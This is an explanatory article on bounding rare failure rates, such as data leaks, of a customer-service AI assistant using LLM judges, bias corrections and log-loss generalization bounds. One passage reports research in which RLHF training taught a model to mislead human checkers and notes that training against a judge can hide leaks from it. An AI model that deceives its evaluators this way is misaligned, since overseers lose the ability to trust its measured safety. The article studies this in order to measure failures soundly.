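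Lee and colleagues illustrate the bias with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its scores overstate a model's accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understate it when the true value is higher. A model that is right half the time gets an average score of 60%. In simulations with 1,000 test answers, 95% intervals built from the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. Corrected intervals, which used another 200 answers with human labels, contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

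When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected leak rate. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, the judge flags about 1.06% of conversations, and the formula correctly returns a leak rate of 0.1%. If the company had assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, the formula would have returned 0.27%, and with an assumed rate of 1.06% it would have returned zero.

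Sensitivity is also an estimate. Suppose the company tests the judge on 30 known leaks and it catches 18. The observed sensitivity is 60%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 41% to 77%. To be 95% confident in the final bound, the company can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and 2.5% for the flag rate. With no flags in 3,000 conversations, the flag rate is then at most 0.123%, and the leak rate is at most

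0.123% / 0.41 ≈ 0.30%.

If the judge catches 180 of 300 known leaks, the bound falls to about 0.23%. If it catches all 30 of the original leaks, the bound is 0.14%.

At a leak rate of 0.1%, experts would have to label about 30,000 conversations to find 30 real leaks, so the company would probably have its testers write some. The judge may detect these invented leaks more reliably than real ones, which would make the bound too low.

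When the judge does flag some conversations, the uncertainty has three sources. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²,

where f is the flag rate in n conversations, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known safe and known failed conversations used to test the judge. If failures are rare, p² makes the last term negligible and the middle one dominates. In the leak example, reducing the standard error from that term to 0.05 percentage points would take about 114,000 conversations that experts had confirmed as safe. The company would do better to have experts read 3,000 conversations and leave out the judge.

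Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using, assuming that it can label unlimited outputs for free. When the failure rate is 50% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula requires both to be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels on a random sample of outputs. The minimum rises to about 96% for a failure rate of 5%, and to about 99.9% for a failure rate of 0.1%. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

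### Random errors and hostile errors

Learning theorists have studied how many wrong labels a training algorithm can tolerate, and the answer depends heavily on how the errors arise. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, consider a teacher who gives the wrong label with the same probability η for every example, independently. A rule with true error rate d then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

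d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d.

This is the Rogan–Gladen relation for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 1 − η. As long as η is below one half, a rule with a higher true error rate also has more disagreements. Given enough examples, the algorithm can therefore find a good rule by picking the one with the fewest disagreements. In Angluin and Laird's bound, the number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so a noise rate of 40% multiplies the number by 25.

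Some algorithms have to be redesigned to handle mislabelled examples. A simple method for learning a list of conditions starts with every possible condition and deletes any that a positive example contradicts, so one mislabelled example can permanently remove a correct condition. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, shows that any efficient algorithm that uses its examples only to estimate probabilities can be adapted to work at every noise rate below one half.

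Hostile errors are far more damaging. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary who knows the right answer control a share η of the examples. The adversary can change the inputs as well as the labels. For almost any class of rules, no algorithm can then reach an error rate of ε unless

η < ε / (1 + ε),

however many examples it gets. For a 10% error rate, the adversary's share must be below 9.1%. For 0.1%, it must be just below 0.1%.

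The proof uses two inputs, u and w, and two rules, one that labels only u positive and one that labels only w positive. The truly positive input makes up a share ε of the genuine positive examples. The adversary inserts the other input, mislabelled as positive, so that it makes up a share η of the sample and the truly positive input makes up (1 − η)ε. These shares are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), so the sample then looks the same whichever rule is right.

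An algorithm can tolerate somewhat more noise if its final rule may toss a coin on disputed inputs, because the rule is then wrong on them only half the time. For one class of rules, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives such a method, which tolerates a noise rate of nearly 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 16.7% when ε is 10%.

A judge's errors usually fit neither model. A judge tends to miss the same kinds of leak repeatedly, so its errors aren't random flips, but they needn't have been arranged to do the most harm either. The company still can't use the more generous limit for random noise unless it has evidence that the errors are unrelated to the content of the conversations.

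### Adding a small expert-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, avoids modelling the judge's errors. The judge labels all n conversations, experts label a random sample of m others, and the judge labels those too. The estimate is

judge's flag rate on the n conversations + average of (expert label − judge label) on the m conversations.

The second term corrects the judge's average bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise, because disagreements between judge and expert add variance.

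When failures are rare, the PPI estimate can be worse than one made without the judge. In the leak example, the judge and the expert disagree on about 1.04% of conversations, mostly because of false alarms, while leaks occur in only 0.1%. The PPI estimate therefore has about ten times the variance of the leak rate computed from the m expert-labelled conversations alone.

A later version, PPI++, lets the company choose how much weight λ to give the judge:

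expert failure rate on the m conversations + λ × (judge's flag rate on the n − judge's flag rate on the m).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. In the leak example the best λ is about 0.06, and even with unlimited labels from the judge, the variance falls by only 3%. The gain is much larger for common failures. If 30% of replies are unhelpful and the judge is right 90% of the time on both helpful and unhelpful replies, the variance falls by about 60%, which is like having 2.5 times as many expert labels.

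Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method of this kind can be in large samples, and that even ordinary PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can stay accurate when the failure rate changes. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both failures and safe replies, and the company calibrates it on a set in which half of the replies are failures. The two kinds of error cancel in that set, so PPI makes no correction. In use, 10% of replies are failures and the judge flags 18%. PPI gives 18%, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8, or 10%.

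Both methods usually come with approximate intervals based on the normal distribution. These work well when the sample contains many failures, but a company with few or none needs an exact calculation like the one for the 30 known leaks.

### PAC labelling

A company may want a correctly labelled dataset instead of a single failure rate. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) have a model label every item and ask experts to relabel the ones it is least sure of. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, at most a fraction ε of the final labels differ from those the experts would have given. The dataset is fixed and the probability covers only the procedure's random choices, so the method needs no assumption about where the data came from.

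The procedure goes as follows:

- The model gives each item a label and an uncertainty score.
- Experts label a small random sample of the items.
- For each possible threshold, the company uses that sample to compute an upper bound on the share of the dataset that has a wrong model label and an uncertainty score at or below the threshold.
- It takes the lowest threshold at which this bound exceeds ε, and experts label every item at or above it.

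As with the ordered thresholds in Learn then Test, the company doesn't have to divide α among the bounds, because the procedure can fail only if the bound is too low at the first threshold where the true error exceeds ε.

The experiments also show how often a model's labels can differ from those of experts. GPT-4o, now an old model, disagreed with the expert labels on 18.6% of items in a misinformation dataset, 24.8% in one on attitudes to global warming in headlines, and 37.7% in one on political bias in news articles. Using its labels whenever it reported less than 10% uncertainty still left errors of 7.1% and 10.1% on the first two. PAC labelling kept errors within a 5% limit but saved only 18%, 28% and 14% of the expert labels on the three datasets, compared with 60% on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On the news articles, sending each item to whichever of GPT-4o and Claude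 3.7 Sonnet was likely to be more reliable raised the saving from 14% to 42%.

A 5% limit on labelling errors is far too loose for leaks. If a PAC-labelled set of 3,000 conversations has none labelled as leaks, up to 150 of the labels could still be wrong, and the certified upper bound on the leak rate would be nearly 6%. For a bound near 0.1%, experts would have to label almost every conversation.

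### When the judge's accuracy depends on the model

A company that measures its judge's sensitivity on one version of the assistant and reuses the figure for the next can go badly wrong, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. Fiedler compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so he could check the judges' verdicts. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a Youden's J of 0.38 when judging Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when judging Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing.

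Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate on these questions. The table shows what each method estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
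| PPI++, separate expert labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two methods confidently pick the wrong model, and the correction makes the error more than twice as large. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch between the two models' error rates, and here J is small. PPI++ gets the direction right, but its interval still misses the true value. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J didn't clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction again confidently picked the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model separately and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

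For the customer-service assistant, suppose the judge catches 60% of the old version's leaks but only 20% of the new version's. If it flags no leaks in 3,000 conversations, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.17% for the old version and 0.5% for the new one.

Training can itself cause such a drop. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, whether those answers are right or only seem right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers, before and after this training. The training made the model better at convincing them, which its developers had not intended, but no better at the tasks. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task.

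If the company trains its assistant on a judge's approval and then tests it with the same judge, the flag rate can fall while the leak rate stays the same. A drop in the judge's sensitivity from 60% to 30% would look like half as many leaks. The company therefore has to measure sensitivity on leaks from the finished model.

### Errors in the reference labels

Each of these repairs measures the judge against reference labels, so errors in those labels carry over to the results. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree about every answer, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, and treat the outcome as the truth. On Chatbot Arena, they treat ordinary users' votes as the truth. Candès and colleagues count errors only against the expert labels, so if the experts are wrong on a share η of items, up to ε + η of the finished labels could be wrong. They also applied their method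 to protein structures, using laboratory results as the reference. By their measure of error, two laboratory structures of the same protein typically differ by about 0.36, which was also the strictest error limit they tested.

If the company's experts overlook 10% of leaks, PPI's estimate will be 10% too low on average, or 0.09% for a true rate of 0.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction will also be wrong, because it uses the judge's sensitivity, which the company can measure only on leaks that its experts recognised. If the judge catches 60% of those and none of the others, its true sensitivity is 54%, and the bound from 3,000 conversations should be 0.18% rather than 0.17%. If a new version of the assistant leaks mostly in ways that neither the experts nor the judge recognise, the true rate could be far higher than the estimates, and more labels from the same experts wouldn't reveal it.

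The company can identify some kinds of leak without an expert's judgement. The matching rule in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* finds exact copies of another customer's details, though it would miss a paraphrase.

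## What has been proved about the log loss of language models?

Measuring log loss doesn't require a judge, because the text shows which token came next. Developers minimise this loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers have computed generalization bounds on it for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### Bits per token

The log loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Suppose a text begins "Your refund will arrive within three", and a model gives "days" a probability of 1/2 and "weeks" a probability of 1/8. If the next word is "days", the loss is 1 bit, and if it is "weeks", the loss is 3 bits. The average over a text is the number of bits per token, which many papers call bits per dimension. Some papers use natural logarithms,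 and their unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.

A bound on log loss is vacuous if it is higher than the loss of a model that guesses at random. Such a model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of 1/V, so its loss is always log₂ V bits, which is 15.62 for GPT-2 (about 50,000 tokens) and 14.97 for Meta's LLaMA2 (about 32,000).

### Three obstacles to a bound

The formula for generalization bounds needs a loss with a limited range, but log loss has no maximum. A model that gives the next token a probability of one in a billion loses 30 bits, and it could lose any amount. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues dealt with this by prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution:

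smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V.

Smoothing gives every token a probability of at least α/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). With α at 10% and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum is 18.9 bits. Smoothing at that level adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A larger α narrows the range of possible losses but usually raises the average loss, so the researchers pick the α that gives the lowest bound and count it as part of the model's description.

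Because tokens in a text depend on each other, Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one example and used its average bits per token as the loss. There are far fewer documents than tokens, which makes the remaining obstacle, the number of weights, much worse. GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million weights, and the bound on its loss was 70.76 bits per token, although its measured loss on new text was only 4.35.

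A training method called SubLoRA shortens the description. It trains a model from scratch, starting from random weights and adjusting only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into LoRA adaptors. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild the starting weights and the matrix, so the description needs little more than the short list, rounded and compressed.

### The first non-vacuous bounds

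SubLoRA lowered the log-loss bound for the smallest GPT-2 architecture to 12.12 bits, the first non-vacuous result for a language model. The bound on top-1 error, the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong, was 96.41%. But the compression badly damaged the model. Its measured loss on new text was 10.53 bits, and its output was often ungrammatical, little more than strings of common words and punctuation.

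Two comparisons show that a bound on log loss can be non-vacuous even when the model has learned nothing about the order of tokens. Lotfi and colleagues also trained models on text with the tokens of each sequence shuffled. The bound on top-1 error became vacuous, but the bound on log loss did not. The same group later computed a bound for a table of how often each token occurs, which ignores context. That bound was 11.3 bits, though it counts tokens instead of documents as examples.

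Larger models had slightly better log-loss bounds, even though the training data stayed the same. The bounds for four architectures with 354 to 849 million parameters were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. The improvement was at most 0.17 bits, and some of the larger models had slightly worse bounds on top-1 error.

### From documents to tokens

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as an example. Suppose that, after "Your refund will arrive within three", real texts continue with "days" 80% of the time and "weeks" 20% of the time. The model above then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4 bits. This is 0.4 bits above the actual loss if the sampled text continues with "days", and 1.6 bits below it if the text continues with "weeks". These differences average to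 zero, since 0.8 × 0.4 equals 0.2 × 1.6.

The same is true at every position, whatever came before it. The running total of the differences is therefore a martingale, which means that its expected change at the next step is always zero. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such totals, so the tokens need not be independent. The rest of the argument is the same as for the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model at once, the average expected loss in the sampled contexts is at most the average loss on the sampled tokens plus the Occam bound's penalty. In that penalty, m is now the number of tokens and Δ is the range of the smoothed loss. The researchers also had the model set a different α for each token, which lowered the bound further.

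With billions of examples, a much longer description can still give a useful bound. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 9 billion tokens, SubLoRA's bound was 10.49 bits. Simply rounding the weights of the published GPT-2 model gave a bound of 7.61 bits, and the rounded model still wrote fluent prose. Its sample text describes a medical study and quotes a researcher from a "Center for Bioethomics", apparently an invented field.

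The largest models came from the LLaMA family. The researchers took published versions with each weight rounded to two, three or four bits, and computed bounds using Amber, a 1.2-trillion-token dataset of web text, code and scientific papers. The bound holds for every model at once, however it was trained, so it applies to LLaMA2 even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly what LLaMA2 was trained on. The table shows the results for two-bit weights at 95% confidence.

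| Model | Log loss bound | Top-1 error bound | Log loss bound, chat version | Top-1 error bound, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 bits | 47.5% | 4.54 bits | 49.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 bits | 47.9% | 4.77 bits | 49.8% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 bits | 56.2% | 6.40 bits | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 bits | 99.99% | 14.97 bits | 99.99% |

The paper's main text gives 6.39 bits and 58.3% for LLaMA2-70B, but its full list of results gives those figures, to within 0.01 bits, for the chat version. The main text probably reports the chat model's results by mistake.

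A model that gave every actual next token a probability of about 5% would have a loss of 4.28 bits. The 70-billion-parameter model predicts text better than the smaller ones, but its bound is looser because its description is ten times as long as the 7-billion-parameter model's. The penalty grows with the square root of that length, so it is about three times as large for the same range of loss. Storing the weights more precisely also lengthens the description, and at four bits per weight the 70-billion-parameter model's bound rises to 7.33 bits.

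The chat versions, which Meta trained further for dialogue, have looser bounds at every size. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that this training made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. A company's assistant is usually a chat model that receives conversations as input, so even the bounds for the chat versions don't apply to its loss in use.

### What the token-level bound certifies

The log loss bounds apply to a model whose weights have been rounded and whose probabilities have been smoothed, which is not quite the model that people use. If a company sampled text from a model smoothed at 10%, about one token in ten would be picked at random from the whole vocabulary, so nobody would deploy it. The bound doesn't carry over to the unsmoothed model, because that model's log loss on a single token has no upper limit. The top-1 error bounds apply to the rounded model without smoothing,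 because the error on each token is always 0 or 1.

The bound applies to the model's loss averaged over the positions in the sampled text. At each position, the context is fixed and only the next token is redrawn from the real distribution. If "Your refund will arrive within three" is in the sample, the average includes the model's expected loss over the tokens that might have followed it. The bound doesn't cover the model's predictions after a context that isn't in the sample, such as "Your parcel was lost in" if that never appears there.

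A model can therefore fail completely in new contexts with almost no effect on its bound. Suppose someone adds a rule that makes LLaMA2-7B guess at random whenever a text contains a phrase that never appears in Amber. Describing the rule takes perhaps a few hundred bits, compared with 14 billion for the weights, so the bound hardly changes. The 2023 bound does cover the average loss on new documents from the same source, but only for models compressed so heavily that they could barely produce coherent text.

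Lotfi and colleagues argue that a model must still generalize to do well on the certified quantity. Many contexts have several plausible next tokens, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well just by remembering which one followed in the sample. They used LLaMA2-7B to estimate how widely the plausible next tokens vary, and found that the variation stayed high even hundreds of tokens into a text. This makes it likely that a model with a good bound also predicts well in new contexts, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

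In some uses, the contexts do come from the sample. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known one and use a model to choose which amino acids to change. For a model with 94 million parameters trained on antibody sequences, the bound on log loss was 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for guessing uniformly among its 29 tokens.

### Why the bound improves with scale

The LLaMA2 bounds get worse as the models grow because the amount of data stays the same, but in practice developers train larger models on more data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed computing budget between model size and data to minimize the loss. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, whatever the budget.

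They also replace Azuma's inequality with a more precise one. Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it allows for a loss that swings between its extremes at every token. The new inequality, based on a 1975 result by David Freedman, also uses how far the loss on each token typically falls from what the model itself would expect. This can be measured on the training data. Let C be the length of the model's description in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. Leaving out a negligible term for confidence, the certified loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

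C·log V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + quantization gap,

where Σ measures the variation in the loss, √(2C) is the cost of smoothing, and the quantization gap is the loss added by rounding the weights.

Finzi and colleagues give an example with three bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, which makes C about 1/9. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first term is about 1.2 nats and smoothing adds about 0.5. In total, the bound adds about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2 nats. With Azuma's inequality, the penalty for the model's description alone would be at least 2.6 nats.

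Three things determine the size of this gap, and each behaves differently as models grow:

- The number of parameters per token stays constant under compute-optimal training, so C does too if the number of bits per parameter is fixed.
- The variation in the loss falls, because larger models make better predictions.
- The quantization gap falls, because rounding does less damage to larger models.

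Finzi and colleagues checked this on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but the researchers left out the largest because it failed to quantize properly. They fitted the variation as 0.27 + 8337 × N^(−0.54), where N is the number of parameters. The fitted value falls from about 0.67 at 100 million parameters to 0.39 at a billion, and never goes below 0.27. With four bits per parameter, the two falling parts contributed only a fraction of a nat. Most of the gap came from C·log V and the smoothing cost, neither of which fell.

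The claim that larger models "provably" generalize better combines a theorem, which gives a valid bound for each model, with measured trends. The bound will keep improving as models grow only if variation and rounding error keep falling, and Finzi and colleagues say they can't fully explain why these fall.

### How much a model learns from its data

The gap would shrink much faster if larger models could be described in fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues argue that this should be possible, using a method called prequential coding. In this method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the model's predictions, and both then train on it in the same way. They repeat this for each new piece, and the receiver ends up with the text and the trained model.

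The message takes as many bits as the model's total loss during training. Encoding the same text with the finished model would take fewer, and the difference estimates how much information the model has absorbed. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, while the size of the stored weights grows in direct proportion to that number. Using the size of the stored weights still gave tighter bounds at Pythia's sizes, but the estimate should become smaller than the stored weights at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

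The subtraction was only a heuristic, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of it, in which the difference is an upper limit on the length of a description of the trained weights. The code for that description depends on the training algorithm and the inputs it received. A certificate needs a code fixed before anyone sees the data, so anyone using this result in a certificate would have to check that the code qualifies.

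### Tighter and broader results in 2026

*Requential Coding* (2026) uses self-generated training data to find shorter descriptions, which it then uses in Finzi and colleagues' bound. For compute-optimal models trained on OpenWebText, the certified gap fell to 0.26 nats, or about 0.4 bits, at 247 million parameters, while bounds based on ordinary rounding got worse as the models grew. The 0.26-nat gap is far below the 1.8 nats in the earlier example, but the models are small, and losses per token are comparable only between models that tokenize text the same way.

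*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) bounds the excess log loss on new documents, which the token-level bounds do not cover. Excess log loss is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. The bound shrinks as the number of training documents grows. It also shrinks as each document gets longer, because a long document gives the model more evidence about its subject.

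This learnability theorem has unspecified constants, so it gives no number for any trained model. It also assumes that training finds the best model in its class, and that the text comes from a particular formula that combines general rules of language with a context specific to each document. Kong and colleagues say that the formula isn't meant to generate text. In real text, most tokens have a negligible chance of coming next, which the formula can't reproduce.

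None of these results covers a current frontier model. The largest certified model is still LLaMA2-70B, from 2023. Outsiders can't compute such a bound for a model whose weights are secret, but its developer could. For a hypothetical model with a trillion two-bit parameters, 20 trillion training tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the two main terms in Finzi and colleagues' bound add up to about 1.2 nats, or 1.7 bits.

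A developer who only wants to know the log loss can get a better bound by testing the finished model on new text. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* says this of its own method, which measures a model's complexity by the features active inside it. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the method gives a bound of 13.60 bits, of which about 6.5 are a penalty for complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the finished model with the same 70,000 test sequences, would add less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss. The resulting bound would also cover the average loss on new contexts from the same source. The customer-service company could run such a test on its own conversations if it first smoothed the assistant's probabilities.

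## Can a bound on log loss be turned into a bound on behaviour?

A bound on log loss limits how badly a model predicts text from some source, but the company wants to know how often its assistant will leak data in text the assistant writes itself. Theorems connect these two quantities, but they require either an extremely small excess log loss or strong assumptions about the class of models.

### How an average hides random guessing

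The bound for LLaMA2-7B was 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 bits for random guessing. By Markov's inequality, at most 4.28/14.97 of the tokens, or about 29%, can have a loss as high as that of guessing. The bound could therefore hold even if the model did no better than guessing on a kind of text that makes up less than 29% of the tokens.

To reach 29%, the model would have to predict every other token with certainty. It can't, because real text often has several plausible continuations. If the lowest achievable average on the other tokens is f bits, the limit becomes

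(4.28 − f) / (14.97 − f).

This is about 18% for f = 2 and 11% for f = 3.

Customer-service conversations probably make up a very small share of a web dataset. Suppose they account for 0.01% of the tokens. If a model guessed at random on those tokens instead of predicting them at 2 bits per token, its average loss over the whole dataset would rise by only 0.0013 bits per token. The bound could rule this out only if it were within 0.0013 bits of the lowest achievable loss.

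The company can avoid this dilution by measuring log loss only on customer-service conversations. But leaks are also rare among those conversations, so the company still needs a way to derive the probability of a leak from log loss.

### What excess log loss says about an event

The log loss of any model has two parts:

average log loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence.

The entropy is the average log loss of a model that assigns the true probabilities. It measures how varied real text is, and it is the same for every model. The KL divergence is a model's log loss in excess of the entropy, and only this part constrains what the model does.

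In the refund example, the true probabilities of "days" and "weeks" were 80% and 20%, and the model gave them 1/2 and 1/8. Its average loss was 1.4 bits. The entropy of the true distribution is 0.72 bits, so the excess loss is 0.68 bits, or 0.47 nats. The model's two probabilities add up to 5/8, so it gives the remaining 3/8 to words that never come next in real text.

The excess limits how large this remainder can be. If an event never occurs in the true distribution, then

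probability of the event under the model ≤ 1 − e^(−KL),

with the KL divergence in nats. To see why, suppose the model gives the event a probability of q. Only 1 − q is left for real texts. The cheapest way to share it out is to multiply every true probability by 1 − q, which adds log(1/(1 − q)) to the loss on every real text. Any other division costs more on average, so the KL divergence is at least log(1/(1 − q)), and rearranging gives the inequality. In the refund example, the model multiplies both true probabilities by 5/8, so the limit of 3/8 is exact.

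The excess for a whole reply is the sum of the average excesses at each token. The table shows what different amounts of excess allow for a 500-token reply.

| Excess per token (nats) | Excess per reply (nats) | Highest probability of an event absent from real text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.002 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.00002 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

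To get the 0.1% that 3,000 clean conversations already support, the company would need an excess of about 0.000002 nats per token.

Few events have a true probability of exactly zero. If an event occurs at rate p in real text and at rate q under the model, then kl(p‖q) is at most the KL divergence, where kl is the function from the PAC-Bayes bound. A model that raises the probability of a response from one in a million to one in a thousand has an excess loss of about 0.001 nats per response. At an ordinary loss of 2 nats per token, a 500-token response has a total loss of about 1,000 nats, so the excess is about one millionth of the total.

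Log loss penalises a model mainly for assigning too little probability to what people write, and much less for assigning some probability to what they don't. For example, if people give a response one time in a thousand and the model gives it one time in a million, the model's excess log loss is about 0.006 nats.

The excess log loss also covers only contexts that occur in real text. Once the model writes a token that never follows such a context in real text, a bound on the excess doesn't constrain the rest of its reply.

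### The entropy is unknown

To use the inequality, the company needs the KL divergence, which is the log loss minus the entropy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle* that nobody can estimate this divergence in general, because it depends on the unknown true probability of each text.

The log loss is an upper limit on the KL divergence, since the entropy of text can't be negative, but this limit is far too high to be useful. With a loss of 4.28 bits, an event within a single token could have a probability of up to 95%. For an event spread over ten tokens, the upper limit on the probability is within a trillionth of 100%.

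A tighter limit needs a lower bound on the entropy, which samples can't provide without further assumptions. For example, if a short program computes a string of digits from a fixed secret key, the string has no entropy, but to anyone without the key it looks completely random.

Researchers estimate the lowest achievable loss by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and extending it to unlimited model size and training data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 put it at 1.69 nats per token for its training text. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same formula to data reconstructed from the study's plots and got 1.82. These estimates differ by more than 60,000 times the 0.000002 nats that the company would need to resolve.

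In distillation, however, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one, the company can estimate the excess log loss directly, because the larger model supplies the true distribution and the company can compute the probability it gives to any reply. This estimate only measures how closely the small model follows the large one.

### A perfect imitator also copies the failures

If a model's excess log loss is zero, its probabilities exactly match those of the text it learned from. If 1% of the training conversations contain a leak, such a model leaks in 1% of its own conversations. A model that leaks in only 0.01% is safer, but its log loss on the training conversations is higher by at least 0.036 nats per conversation. Lower log loss therefore makes a model safer only if the text it imitates is safe.

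### Learning from an expert who never leaks

The company could choose what the assistant imitates, for example by training it on conversations held by careful staff. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies guarantees for this kind of training, called behaviour cloning, in which a model learns from recorded demonstrations to predict an expert's next action. If the actions are tokens and the training loss is log loss, this is next-token prediction.

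The guarantee bounds how much less reward the copy earns than the expert when the copy acts on its own. The reward can be any score whose total over a task lies between 0 and R, and the learner does not need access to it. For example, the reward could be 1 for a conversation without a leak and 0 otherwise, in which case R = 1. The main assumption, called realizability, is that the model class Π contains a model that behaves exactly like the expert.

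Earlier analyses bounded the error at each step. A single mistake can take the copy into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it may go on making mistakes. For a task of H steps and n demonstrations, the shortfall in reward was therefore at most about

R × H × log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Foster and colleagues show that with log loss the factor H disappears if the expert is deterministic and the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If each step has its own parameters, the factor remains.

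For a deterministic expert, an argument much like the one for choosing among system prompts explains the result. The expert's own policy predicts every demonstrated action with certainty, so the model with the lowest log loss must do so too. By the same union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, that model departs from the expert in at most

(log |Π| + log 1/δ) / n

of conversations, however long they are. If the staff vary their wording at random but never leak, a standard argument about maximum likelihood (choosing the model that gives the data the highest probability) limits the leak rate to twice this number.

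For adaptors with an 80-bit description, like the smallest guardrail adaptors, the company would need about 117,000 demonstrations to limit leaks to 0.1% at 95% confidence. For models with a 14-billion-bit description, the size of the two-bit LLaMA2-7B, it would need about 19 trillion.

This guarantee doesn't require the entropy because it assumes realizability, meaning that the class contains the expert. Under that assumption, the chosen model must fit the demonstrations at least as well as the true distribution does. But the company can't check this assumption, and an exact copy of its support staff is unlikely to be among 2^80 small adaptors. Foster and colleagues extend their results to classes that don't contain the expert, but leave a thorough study of that case to later work.

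Randomness in the expert also matters when reward builds up over the steps. If each step can earn up to one point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of H for an expert whose actions are partly random, even with log loss. The number grows only in proportion to H if, roughly, the expert can recover from a bad action. Foster and colleagues also prove that letting the learner query the expert during training can't improve the guarantee without further assumptions.

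In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the copy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The results of their small language-generation experiments were broadly the same, though the pattern was less clear.

### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues replace the average excess with a measure of how often the model gives a real response far too little probability. For a number N, the coverage profile is

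Cov_N = share of real responses for which (true probability) / (model's probability) ≥ N.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, while the coverage profile describes the ratio's upper tail. A low coverage profile is good because it means the model assigns far too little probability to only a few real responses.

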